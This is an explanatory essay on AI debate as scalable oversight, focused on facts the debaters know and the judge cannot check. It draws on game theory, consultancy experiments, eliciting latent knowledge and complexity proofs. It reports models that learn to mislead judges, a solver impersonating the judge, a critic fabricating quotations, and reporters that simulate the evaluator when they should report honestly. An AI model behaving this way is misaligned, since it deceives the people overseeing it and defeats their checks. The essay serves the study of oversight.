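# AI Debate as Oversight When the Debaters Know Facts the Judge Cannot Check

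## How debate is meant to let a weak judge oversee a stronger system

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads the argument and picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed the method chiefly as a way of training AI systems. The winner of each debate receives a reward, so over many debates both systems learn to make the kinds of arguments that win. The method therefore depends on honest arguments winning. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors can no longer evaluate.

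### Rewarding what the judge approves

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which each answer the model produces gets a score and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score can come from an answer key if one exists, but there is no key for a summary of a long document or advice on a policy, so a judge has to score it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judge is a person or a model that imitates people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, it is another language model. Either way, training rewards answers the judge approves of, so it rewards correctness only to the extent that the judge can recognise it.

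Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. A person could never perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge them by watching. In harder tasks, the answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A developer could train a second system to point out these flaws, but the person may find it hard to assess an alleged flaw, or a rebuttal to it. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed debate, in which the systems keep answering each other until the person has enough information to decide.

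Recent experiments show that a judge's approval can rise without any gain in correctness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small language model on grade-school maths problems without the correct solutions, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Zhou had suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and the gap between approval and accuracy was small where the model was mostly right. A judge that had to commit to its own answer before using the one on offer accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, against 71.9% for a judge merely told to recompute. But this remedy depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. In Zhou's analysis, the rate of false acceptances can be as high as the judge's own error rate, so the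 bound offers no guarantee when the judge has no means of working out the answer.

Whether human judges fall for the same thing is less settled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people with a few minutes per item approved wrong answers more often after the model was trained with RLHF, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and attributed much of this to major bugs. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. The case for worrying about human judges therefore rests more on reasoning about incentives, and on results with model judges, than on the 2024 study.

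### The debate game

The basic game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so that whatever one gains the other loses.

Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge something along the lines of "choose the agent that said the most useful true thing." In their version neither agent has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters usually assign opposite answers anyway, to see whether the honest side wins. The debaters' statements matter mainly during training. Afterwards the system can stop at step two and give its answer, having learned, if all goes well, to give answers that would withstand an opponent's criticism. Both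 debaters can be copies of a single network, which keeps them evenly matched. If a dishonest debater were much stronger than its opponent, it might win with false claims that the opponent could not refute.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

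"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the idea with the board game Go. If a program far stronger than any human recommends a move, a novice cannot judge it but can watch two copies of the program play on from that position and count the score at the end. The reason for the move lies in an enormous tree of possible continuations, and a single game follows only one branch. When both players are strong and each is looking for the other's weakest point, that branch is evidence about the whole tree.

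A shorter announcement, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), applies the idea to ordinary language with a debate about where to go on holiday. Two agents give their answers: Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped reading here would side with Bob because Bali is warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends there if Bob's claim is true and Alice has no rebuttal.

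Three features of this exchange support the case for debate. First, the judge only has to decide how long an expedited passport takes, which can be looked up, rather than compare the beaches, temperatures and prices of Alaska and Bali. Second, Alice cannot switch to Hawaii, because dropping her original answer counts as losing. Third, the debate ends when one agent resigns because it expects no further statement to change the judge's mind. It does not end when the judge feels certain, because that certainty was misplaced after both the second and third statements.

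Under that stopping rule, a resignation shows that the losing side has run out of persuasive replies. It is evidence for the winner's claim only if a true reply, when one exists, would persuade the judge.

### Zero-sum games, equilibrium and value

The claim that honesty wins is about the equilibrium of a game, so stating it requires terms from game theory. A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss. In an example from *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015), each player picks one of two actions without seeing the other's choice, and the second player then pays the first the amount in the table.

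| | Second player: action 1 | Second player: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First player: action 1 | 2 | 3 |
| First player: action 2 | 1 | 0 |

Playing action 1 guarantees the first player at least 2, and the second player's own action 1 limits the second player's loss to 2. The top-left cell is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The first player would get only 1 by switching, and the second would lose 3. The value of the game is 2, the amount that the first player can guarantee and the second can hold her to.

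Many games have no stable cell. In another of Karlin and Peres's examples, Hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two in his right, and Chooser picks a hand and keeps what is in it. Either player can exploit a choice they can predict, so both have to randomise. If each chooses left two times in three, Chooser wins two thirds of a coin on average, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value in this sense if the players can randomise.

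In a simplified debate with invented numbers, both debaters know the right answer, and each chooses whether to argue for it or for the same wrong answer. If they argue for different answers, the judge picks the right one 80% of the time. If they argue for the same answer, each wins half the time. The table shows Alice's chance of winning; Bob wins otherwise.

| | Bob argues for the true answer | Bob argues for the false answer |
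|---|---|---|
| Alice argues for the true answer | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Alice argues for the false answer | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The only equilibrium is the top-left cell, where both debaters are honest, because a debater who switches to the false answer cuts their chance of winning from 50% to 20%. If the judge sided with the honest debater only 30% of the time instead of 80%, the only equilibrium would be the bottom-right cell, where both lie. The value of the game is 0.5 in both cases because the game is symmetric, so a balanced win rate is not evidence that the debaters are telling the truth. If the judge is right exactly half the time, all four cells are 0.5, so every combination is an equilibrium and the reward gives neither debater a reason to prefer the truth.

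The theory of debate is an attempt to show that a limited judge can be on the right side of that line for very hard questions. Irving and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect for an idealised, error-free judge, which reaches every problem in a large class known as PSPACE. Training real models is a rougher business. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. In the debate version one copy of the model wrote a solution and another criticised it. If a fraction r of the judge's votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r. (The rewards add up to one, not zero, but this leaves the equilibria as they were.)

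Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. Well before the end of training, almost all its solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or a critic, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. The gain in accuracy is modest, but the stability is more useful because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

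In early runs of the same experiments, which had no word limit, the critic won on almost every problem simply by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think the players will probably exploit the judge by default unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and these easily swayed the judge even though it could check them against the solution itself. Giving the solver another turn to reply fixed much of the problem.

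### Consultancy, the comparison condition

To test whether the opponent in a debate helps the judge, experimenters need a version without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The judge sees both possible answers, questions the consultant and chooses when to stop. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge has the same amount to read in both conditions.

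Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. A model trained on human approval may learn to mislead, so the consultant is instructed to mislead in half of all cases. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy.

Forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would never have given makes consultancy look worse than ordinary advice, and so makes debate look better by comparison. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore used open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for its own answer. Their debates added a critic that was free to agree or disagree. On programming and logic problems, debate still scored 7 to 16 points higher on a measure that weighs right and wrong answers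 equally, but only for three of the five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge treated its objections as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

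The choice of judge also mattered in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In one condition, reading a debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from about 85% to 90%, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

### When the last statement is out of the judge's reach

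Elasky and colleagues distinguish between checking a claim and accepting it as testimony, which assumes that the judge has something to check the claim against. Their judges could see the problem and the proposed solution, as could those of Kenton and colleagues. The holiday debate also depends on a claim the judge can check, since anyone can find out how long an expedited passport takes.

Suppose, though, that the answer depends on an internal backlog report from the passport office, which both agents have read and the judge cannot obtain. Bob says that expedited passports still take two weeks, while Alice says that the backlog has pushed the wait to nine. Either agent could make its claim just as easily if it were false, and another round of debate would only add more claims that the judge cannot check. The liar's story no longer has to fit anything the judge can inspect, and the honest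 agent can find the exact point of disagreement but cannot prove its side. Unless the judge has some other way to tell the two claims apart, the 80% in the table falls towards 50%, and the incentive to be honest shrinks with it.

Irving and colleagues noted that, in the extreme case, two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. For questions that involve more material than a person could read, they let the agents show the judge small pieces of it, such as part of a web page or a single pixel of an image, provided the pieces cannot be faked. Since the AI systems of 2018 were mostly weaker than people, the researchers proposed testing debate by giving the debaters a source that the judge could not see, so that greater knowledge would substitute for better thinking. They also hoped to learn a great deal from debates between humans in which the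 experts had far more time than the judge, a large store of external information, or expertise that the judge lacked.

A judge who is short of time or skill can still follow an argument down to a step small enough to check. But careful reading can't supply a missing fact. When the argument depends on something only the debaters know, it is unclear how much of the case for expecting debate to favor honesty still holds.

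## What it means to know something the judge cannot check

In an AI debate, a fact is private information if it is relevant to the answer, at least one debater knows it, and the judge does not. For example, the contents of the passport office's backlog report are private information if the debaters, Alice and Bob, have read it and the judge has not. How a coin landed is not private information if it rolled under a cupboard before anyone saw it, because the debaters know no more about it than the judge does.

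"Does not know" needs a stricter definition, though, because a judge may also not know something that follows from facts it already has.

### Missing facts and long calculations

Suppose the answer to a question depends on the two prime factors of a very large number. The judge has the number, which determines the factors, but finding them might take centuries. A debater who has found them can state them, and the judge can check them by multiplying. But the contents of the backlog report do not follow from anything the judge has.

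We can separate these cases by imagining an ideal reasoner who has unlimited time and skill but only the judge's material. Let J be that material, X what the debater knows and Y the correct answer. X is private information if learning it would change the ideal reasoner's estimate, that is, if the probability of Y given J and X differs from the probability of Y given J alone. Learning the prime factors would not change the estimate, because the ideal reasoner has already worked them out. Learning of the backlog report might cut the estimated chance of a passport arriving in time from, say, 70% to 5%.

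*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the favourable case, in which a judge who cannot reproduce a computation may still be able to check the resulting claim under a suitable protocol. The experiments of Elasky and colleagues, where the proposed answer is visible, are also examples of this case. Debate can still fail on long calculations because of what *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can find the flaw, but nobody is withholding a fact in those cases.

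Skill and private information are hard to separate when the skill was learned from information the judge lacks. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a variable observable for someone who has direct access to it and latent for everyone else. In one of their examples, a drone streams its camera and its LiDAR, a laser rangefinder, to a human operator. The operator sees every laser point but can't interpret them, while the AI flying the drone can make good guesses about the size and distance of objects. Both have the same readings, and the objects are latent for both. If the AI is applying geometry that anyone could derive, the operator could reach the same guesses through a long calculation. But if the AI learned from thousands of earlier flights how wet leaves scatter a laser, the operator can't work this out by reasoning without data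 from those flights. By the ideal-reasoner test, what the AI learned from them is private information.

### Looking up, showing and asserting

Facts the judge lacks differ in how the judge might get them. The judge can find out some with a phone call or a laboratory test, like the processing time in the original holiday debate. The judge cannot find out others alone, but a debater can prove them by disclosing evidence, such as a quotation that software checks against its source. A debater may withhold this verifiable evidence but cannot fake it. A debater can only assert the remaining facts. Bob's claim of two weeks and Alice's claim of nine are both unverifiable as long as neither agent can show the judge the report.

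A fact can move between these classes when the tools change. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers had inferred the planet from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, but it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. Developers can likewise make some latent facts observable by buying better instruments or adding a quotation checker to a debate, though Friedl and colleagues doubt that this will ever work for every fact of interest. Whether a fact can be checked therefore depends on the judge, the budget and the rules.

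Sometimes a debater could prove a fact but has a reason to keep the proof confidential. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies debates in which one side holds a witness, meaning information that would establish its claim. The witness has to be kept from both the judge and the opponent, because the two may cooperate.

### Which debater knows, and what the fact is about

If both debaters have read the backlog report, each can recognise the other's lies about it. If only Bob has read it, Alice does not know whether to object to his claims about it. If Bob has seen the staffing figures while Alice has seen the number of applications, neither knows the waiting time, though together they could work it out.

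Experimenters often assume that the debaters share all their knowledge. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, describes a rule called cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of its opponent taken from an earlier point in the debate, and may show the judge any answer that contradicts what the opponent says later. The honest debater can choose its questions well because the two debaters are copies of one system, so each knows everything the other knows. If one copy receives a document or a search tool that the other lacks, this assumption no longer holds, and what debate can achieve becomes a separate formal question. In the debates of *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, only the side making the claim receives the witness, whereas in an earlier model that side announced the witness to the opponent and the judge at the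 start.

A debater also has private information about itself. The nine-week passport wait is a fact about the world, but when Alice says "I recommend Alaska because of the wait," she is also making a claim about her own reasons. Friedl and colleagues make a related distinction between truthfulness, which is saying what is true, and honesty, which is saying what one thinks most likely. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen make a mistake and the referee follows them, the call is honest but false. A second referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, ignores their correct report and disallows a good goal. That call is also honest but false. A video review would show that both calls were wrong, but not what either referee believed.

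Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gap closes for an agent with enough ability and information, because its best guess is then always right. A fallible referee does best by calling honestly if an infallible reviewer rewards correct calls. Both results help only where someone can find out the truth.

### Hard cases

A line in a document the judge hasn't read is the easiest case to classify, because the judge lacks the fact and a debater can disclose it. Barnes and colleagues tried debates in which the debaters had the full text and the judge saw only limited quotations, before they settled on physics puzzles. Checking a quotation confirms only that the document contains the line. The line may still be wrong, or retracted on a later page, so the judge depends on an opponent who has read the full text.

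The result of an experiment that nobody has repeated seems similar, but disclosing the record of it proves less. A laboratory notebook shows that someone wrote down a number, but the judge has to trust that the number came from the instrument. If the judge can run the experiment again, the result is like a fact the judge can look up, but this is impossible if the experiment measured a unique event, such as an eclipse. Barnes and colleagues had a related problem with a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the toy springs. Videos settled what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. The team dropped the question because they did not expect debate to work when all a debater can offer is that it has seen the result. No chain of argument would lead the judge to the result without the video, and a judge who could watch the video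 would hardly need a debate.

An expert's hunch, learned from millions of examples, is harder to classify. The expert may be unable to state it, so disclosing it would mean handing over the examples, which the judge could not absorb. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* uses dog breeds as an example. Written instructions might, with effort, teach a person to recognise a husky, but it is much less clear how to write down what a network has learned about protein folding. A judge can still test a hunch against cases with known answers, though the same essay shows how such a test can mislead. If every labelled husky was photographed on snow, then "white pixels in the bottom half" scores as well as "large, fluffy and rather like a wolf", and the two rules give different answers only when a husky is photographed on grass. A track record is therefore good evidence about similar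 cases but weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, where the judge most needs help.

When a debate is about a user's own taste and the user is the judge, the judge holds the private information and the debaters have to guess. If someone else is judging and the debaters have read the user's messages, the user's preferences are private information like any other fact about the world. There may also be no fact to know. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) uses subjective questions with no correct answer. Because it could not measure the judge's accuracy, the study measured the models' beliefs beforehand and checked whether the winner had been defending its own view.

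The judge has the least evidence about a model's real reason for an answer, because no outside document records it. The judge can still test a stated reason indirectly. If Alice claims to prefer Alaska because of the passport delay, the judge can remove the delay from the question and see whether Alice's recommendation changes. If it stays the same, the delay was not decisive. A change suggests that the delay made a difference, but other reasons may also have mattered, and a debater that recognises the test can change its recommendation to match the reason it gave.

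### Inaccessible information

Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate, has argued that much of what AI systems learn will be hard for developers to access by training alone. He calls this inaccessible information. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the idea with a world that has machine learning but has not discovered Newton's laws. Its scientists train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the model predicts future positions very well. They also want it to explain why the planets move as they do. They can reward accurate predictions, because they can watch the sky, and they can reward explanations that are short and plausible. But they can't reward explanations for being true, because they don't know the laws, so they may end up with a model that is good at sounding plausible.

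Christiano's examples pair an accessible question with an inaccessible one, such as what Alice will say and what she is thinking, or what a person's financial statement shows and how much money they really have. Another pair applies directly to debate, namely whether an argument is convincing and whether it is correct. Christiano worries that training will produce an "instrumental policy" of giving whatever answer will score best, which is the true answer when people can check it and the one they find most believable when they can't.

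A commenter on the reply questioned whether the model in the story would have discovered Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers predicted the movements of the stars without them. The objection is fair, because good predictions show that a model has found some regularity, which may not be the fact its developers want to ask about. The argument that a model knows a fact is stronger when the model could hardly have made its prediction without registering that fact. The best-known version of the problem starts from such a case.

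### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates locks and other devices to protect a diamond. For any sequence of actions, a component called the predictor forecasts what the security camera will show. People rate the forecast videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good. Some of those plans might keep the diamond safe, while others might swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce the same video.

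The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Four premises imply that the reporter is hard to train.

1. The predictor has information about the room that the video leaves out.
2. The question has a plain answer that people would understand.
3. People can grade the reporter only on scenes where they can tell what happened.
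4. A reporter can earn perfect grades on those scenes without reporting what the predictor knows.

Christiano and colleagues support the first premise by arguing that the predictor could not forecast a reassuring picture from a hacked camera unless it had somehow registered the hacking. They support the second by considering only straightforward questions about the outside world, not what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. The limit on grading holds because people would often be wrong about complicated scenes, so the developers have to train the reporter on simple ones and hope that its honesty carries over.

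The argument depends mostly on the last premise. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters. The direct translator puts what the predictor knows into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reading the list of actions, and gives that as its answer. When asked whether the diamond is still in the room, the two reporters answer as follows.

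| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a faked camera feed that no person could detect | No | No | Yes |

The reporters agree on every scene that people can grade, so the grades give no reason to prefer one over the other. If the graders make mistakes, the human simulator gets better grades, because it reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would produce the human simulator. They look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject any method that has a plausible way to fail.

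Friedl and colleagues later turned the argument into a theorem. They assume that the evaluator grades answers by its own best guess, that it makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally on the training cases. Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent capable enough to perform optimally under any change of circumstances will simulate the evaluator. The first result shows that training cannot guarantee an honest agent, but it does not establish how likely failure is. It also does not cover training methods that tend to favour honest agents.

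Christiano and colleagues considered whether debate could overcome the problem. They made the generous assumption that debate and similar methods would yield AI assistants that honestly explain what they find, as well as their abilities and resources allow. With this help, people would understand more, grade harder scenes and catch a reporter that simulates an unaided person. Even then, learning to predict something may take much less computing power than learning to explain it. A future network might predict how proteins fold with a fraction of the computing power needed by one that could also explain why. The SmartVault might then exploit some fact about transistors that no assistant could explain with the computing power available, and the reporter would miss it.

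*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* points out that this objection is only about computing power, and that it is hard to see why that should matter so much to someone guarding a precious diamond. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only slightly more computing power than an unsafe system, since otherwise somebody may build the unsafe one. Their thought experiment shows that debate could need too much computing power, but it cannot establish how much, and it does not show that debate must fail to bring out latent knowledge. Their generous assumption also takes the assistants' honesty for granted, so it does not cover a judge who has to choose between two unverifiable claims.

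### Knowledge that leaves traces

One reply is that facts worth knowing usually have effects a judge can observe. If the passport backlog is real, travellers who applied two months ago are still waiting, and Alice can suggest that the judge ask some of them. Neptune was discovered in a similar way. Astronomers used the orbit of Uranus to calculate where to look, and Galle found the planet within about a degree of the predicted position. A debater who knows a hidden fact can often name an observation that would come out differently if the fact were false, and a debate gives it a motive to do so.

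The reply reduces the class of facts that debaters can only assert, but it works best when the debaters don't control the traces. The SmartVault does control them, because it chooses the plan. Christiano and colleagues accept that adding cameras and sensors would be sensible, but they expect a sufficiently sophisticated system to get past them, and they regard a contest between owners and their own security system as dangerous in itself. They also considered looking for traces in the reporter's answers by comparing them across many similar scenes. A human simulator might report a theft where the tampering was obvious and deny one in a nearly identical scene where it was not. Yet a dishonest reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest entry that used pairs of scenes with identical footage, with the diamond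 safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to answer both the same way, so the entry proposed rewarding reporters whose answers differ. But the answers could differ because they follow some other hidden feature of the scene rather than the diamond.

One can also look for traces inside the model. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* argues that developers cannot tell an honest model from a merely plausible one without understanding how the model reaches its answers. Christiano had written that even a crude understanding might help, but he knew of no concrete proposal for getting it. Friedl and colleagues list feedback based on a model's internal workings as a direction for future research. Their theorem doesn't rule out such feedback, since it applies only to training that depends on how the model behaves.

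## What the complexity theorems assume about the facts

The formal case for debate comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems take to solve. Researchers have proved that a weak judge can settle very hard questions by listening to two strong debaters. All of these proofs assume that the judge can access the relevant facts.

### Counting the ones in a hidden string

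A file contains a string of 1,024 bits. Alice and Bob have read the whole string. The judge has not, but can read any single bit. The question is how many of the bits are ones, and the true count is 517.

1. Alice states a total.
2. She splits the total between the left and right halves of the string. Her two numbers must add up to the total.
3. Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong.
4. Alice splits that half's count in the same way, Bob picks again, and so on.
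5. After ten halvings, one bit is left. The judge opens the file there. Alice wins if her claim about the bit is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Suppose Alice says 530. She might give 270 to the left half and 260 to the right, when the true counts are 257 and 260. Bob picks the left half. Any split of 530 would include at least one wrong count, because the two correct counts add up to 517. The same holds at every halving, so Bob can keep picking a half with a false count until Alice is left with a false claim about one bit. If Alice says 517 and gives true counts throughout, Bob has no false count to pick. The honest debater wins every time, and the judge does only ten additions and reads one bit. Irving and colleagues used the same method to count the primes below a huge number, with a judge who tests one number for primality at the end.

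Now suppose the judge cannot open the file, and neither debater can prove to the judge what any bit is. Consider a second string that matches the first except at position 700, where it has a 1 instead of a 0, so its total is 518. If the file holds the second string, an honest Alice says 518, and a lying Bob can steer the argument to position 700 and insist that the bit is 0. If the file holds the first string, a lying Alice can make the same claims, and an honest Bob will steer to the same position. The two debates match word for word, so the judge has to give the same verdict in both and will be wrong in one. If the two strings are equally likely, no way of judging is more accurate than a coin toss, however clever the debaters are.

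In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use this construction in a general proof. For each input bit that can affect the answer, they build one transcript that is consistent with honest play whether the bit is 0 or 1.

The damage depends on the question as well as on the number of unreadable bits. Suppose the judge can read everything except twenty positions, and accepts whatever Alice says about those. Bob can still catch any lie about the other 1,004 bits, so Alice's total can be off by at most twenty. That makes no difference if the question is whether the string has more than 400 ones. But if the question is whether the number of ones is odd or even, a single unreadable bit makes the debate worthless.

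### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues' theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length n of the question, such as n² or n³. Perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go is one example. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge running in polynomial time for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

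The proof replaces the judge with an algorithm H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs yes or no. Alice wants a yes and Bob wants a no. If only Alice speaks, she can win when there is some statement x for which H(q, x) is yes. Problems of this kind form the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once someone has found them. If Bob may reply, Alice needs an x that works against every possible reply y:

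∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = yes

∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds a symbol, ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob. Every PSPACE problem can be written in this form, with a number of turns polynomial in the length of q (a textbook result). So for any such problem we can choose an H that gives Alice a winning strategy exactly when the true answer is yes.

This theorem assumes that the question q contains every fact that can affect the answer, and that the algorithm H can read q. The debaters' only advantage is unlimited computing power, which lets them search an enormous tree of possible arguments. In the hidden-string game, q is the string. A judge who cannot open the file has not received q, so the theorem does not apply.

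Irving and colleagues described these results as analogies and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. They also acknowledged that the theorem does not settle whether people judge well enough to fill the role of H.

### How few bits the judge has to read

A judge does not need to read the whole question. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must read to decide correctly. They prove that the problems debate can settle efficiently are exactly those for which this number grows like log n, where n is the length of the question, so about twenty bits are enough for a question of a million bits. The precise class of problems is PSPACE/poly, which allows the judge some fixed advice for each length of question.

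The method relies on a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of the computation the judge would have had to perform, and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge reads the step number, plus one bit each for the step's output and its two inputs. For a computation with a million steps, that is about 23 bits.

The matching lower bound shows that the judge must be able to check every bit of the question that can affect the answer, not just about twenty of them. Suppose the judge reads ℓ bits and chooses each one based on the bits before it. Each bit has two possible values, and each value can lead the judge to read a different bit next, so there are at most about 2^ℓ bits that the judge could ever read. These must include every bit that can affect the answer, because otherwise a debater could lie about a missing one without being caught. If n bits can affect the answer,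 ℓ must therefore be at least log n.

In any one debate, the judge reads only about twenty bits but must be able to read any of the million, because nobody knows beforehand which ones the debaters will dispute. In theory, limiting the number of checks weakens debate only slightly, and experimenters can impose the same limit on real judges. But debate can fail completely if the judge cannot check particular facts.

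### Debate with an oracle

Most questions about the world depend on facts that don't come with the question as a string of bits. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore adds an oracle, which anyone in the debate can query but nobody can see inside. The oracle stands mainly for human judgment, but also for search results, sensor readings and the outputs of other software. The paper also drops the assumption of unlimited computing power for the honest debater, which must succeed in polynomial time even against a dishonest debater with no limit. The debate is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge need little computation.

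In the simplest version with cross-examination, Alice writes out all T steps of a computation, Bob points to a step he claims is wrong, and the judge checks that step, asking the oracle if necessary. The judge asks the oracle a constant number of questions, however large T is.

People do not always agree, so a second version lets the oracle answer at random, like a rater drawn from a pool. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. Under the researcher's plan, Alice must find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws and run a statistical analysis on the rest. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that a rater would see a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob disputes the estimate, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

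Random steps also give a liar a new way to cheat. In a long simulation, Alice could choose the random outcomes herself so that each step looks plausible but the overall result is very unlikely. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. In the 2023 protocol, each debater supplies a random number, and the protocol uses the sum, which neither of them controls.

The guarantee for random oracles requires that small errors accumulate only to a limited extent. If the oracle's chance of answering yes shifts by at most one percentage point on every question, the chance that the final answer is yes must shift by at most K percentage points, for some fixed K. The judge then needs a number of oracle questions that grows with K² and reaches the right verdict at least 60% of the time. Repetition can raise that rate.

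How the oracle is interpreted matters most when the debaters have private information. In training, a debater that "asks the oracle" uses what it has already learned to predict what a person would say, but when the judge asks, a person answers. The model therefore assumes that the debaters know very well what the judge thinks, and it does not represent facts that the debaters know and the judge does not. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, such analyses treat human judgments as defining what is correct.

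Suppose someone fabricated the data in one of the caffeine trials. Both debaters have read the emails that prove it, but the raters have only the published article, which looks sound. If Bob argues that the trial should be left out, the raters find no clear flaw and Bob loses. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only the answer the raters would have reached by working through every step themselves. Similarly, the human simulator in the SmartVault example reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list an oracle that answers some questions wrongly as an open problem.

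### When neither debater can find the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate makes Alice write out the complete argument in a form that people could check, given enough time, which is a lot of work for large tasks. In the hidden-string game, Alice never has to list the bits, because she and Bob repeatedly break the dispute into smaller ones. But this recursive style of debate is vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem.

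Suppose Alice claims that x, the product of two very large prime numbers, is prime. Both debaters can quickly tell that the claim is false by running a standard test. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor of x. To catch her, Bob has to pick an interval that does contain a factor, and then keep doing so as the intervals shrink, which amounts to factoring x. No publicly known method can do this fast enough when the primes are large, so neither debater can find the flaw in Alice's argument, even though both know it has one.

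This failure is the reverse of the one in the hidden-string game. The judge could easily check the last step of the argument about x with a single division, but Bob can't lead the judge to the right place. In the hidden-string game, Bob knows the right place, but the judge can't read the bit there. A protocol that solves one of these problems won't necessarily help with the other.

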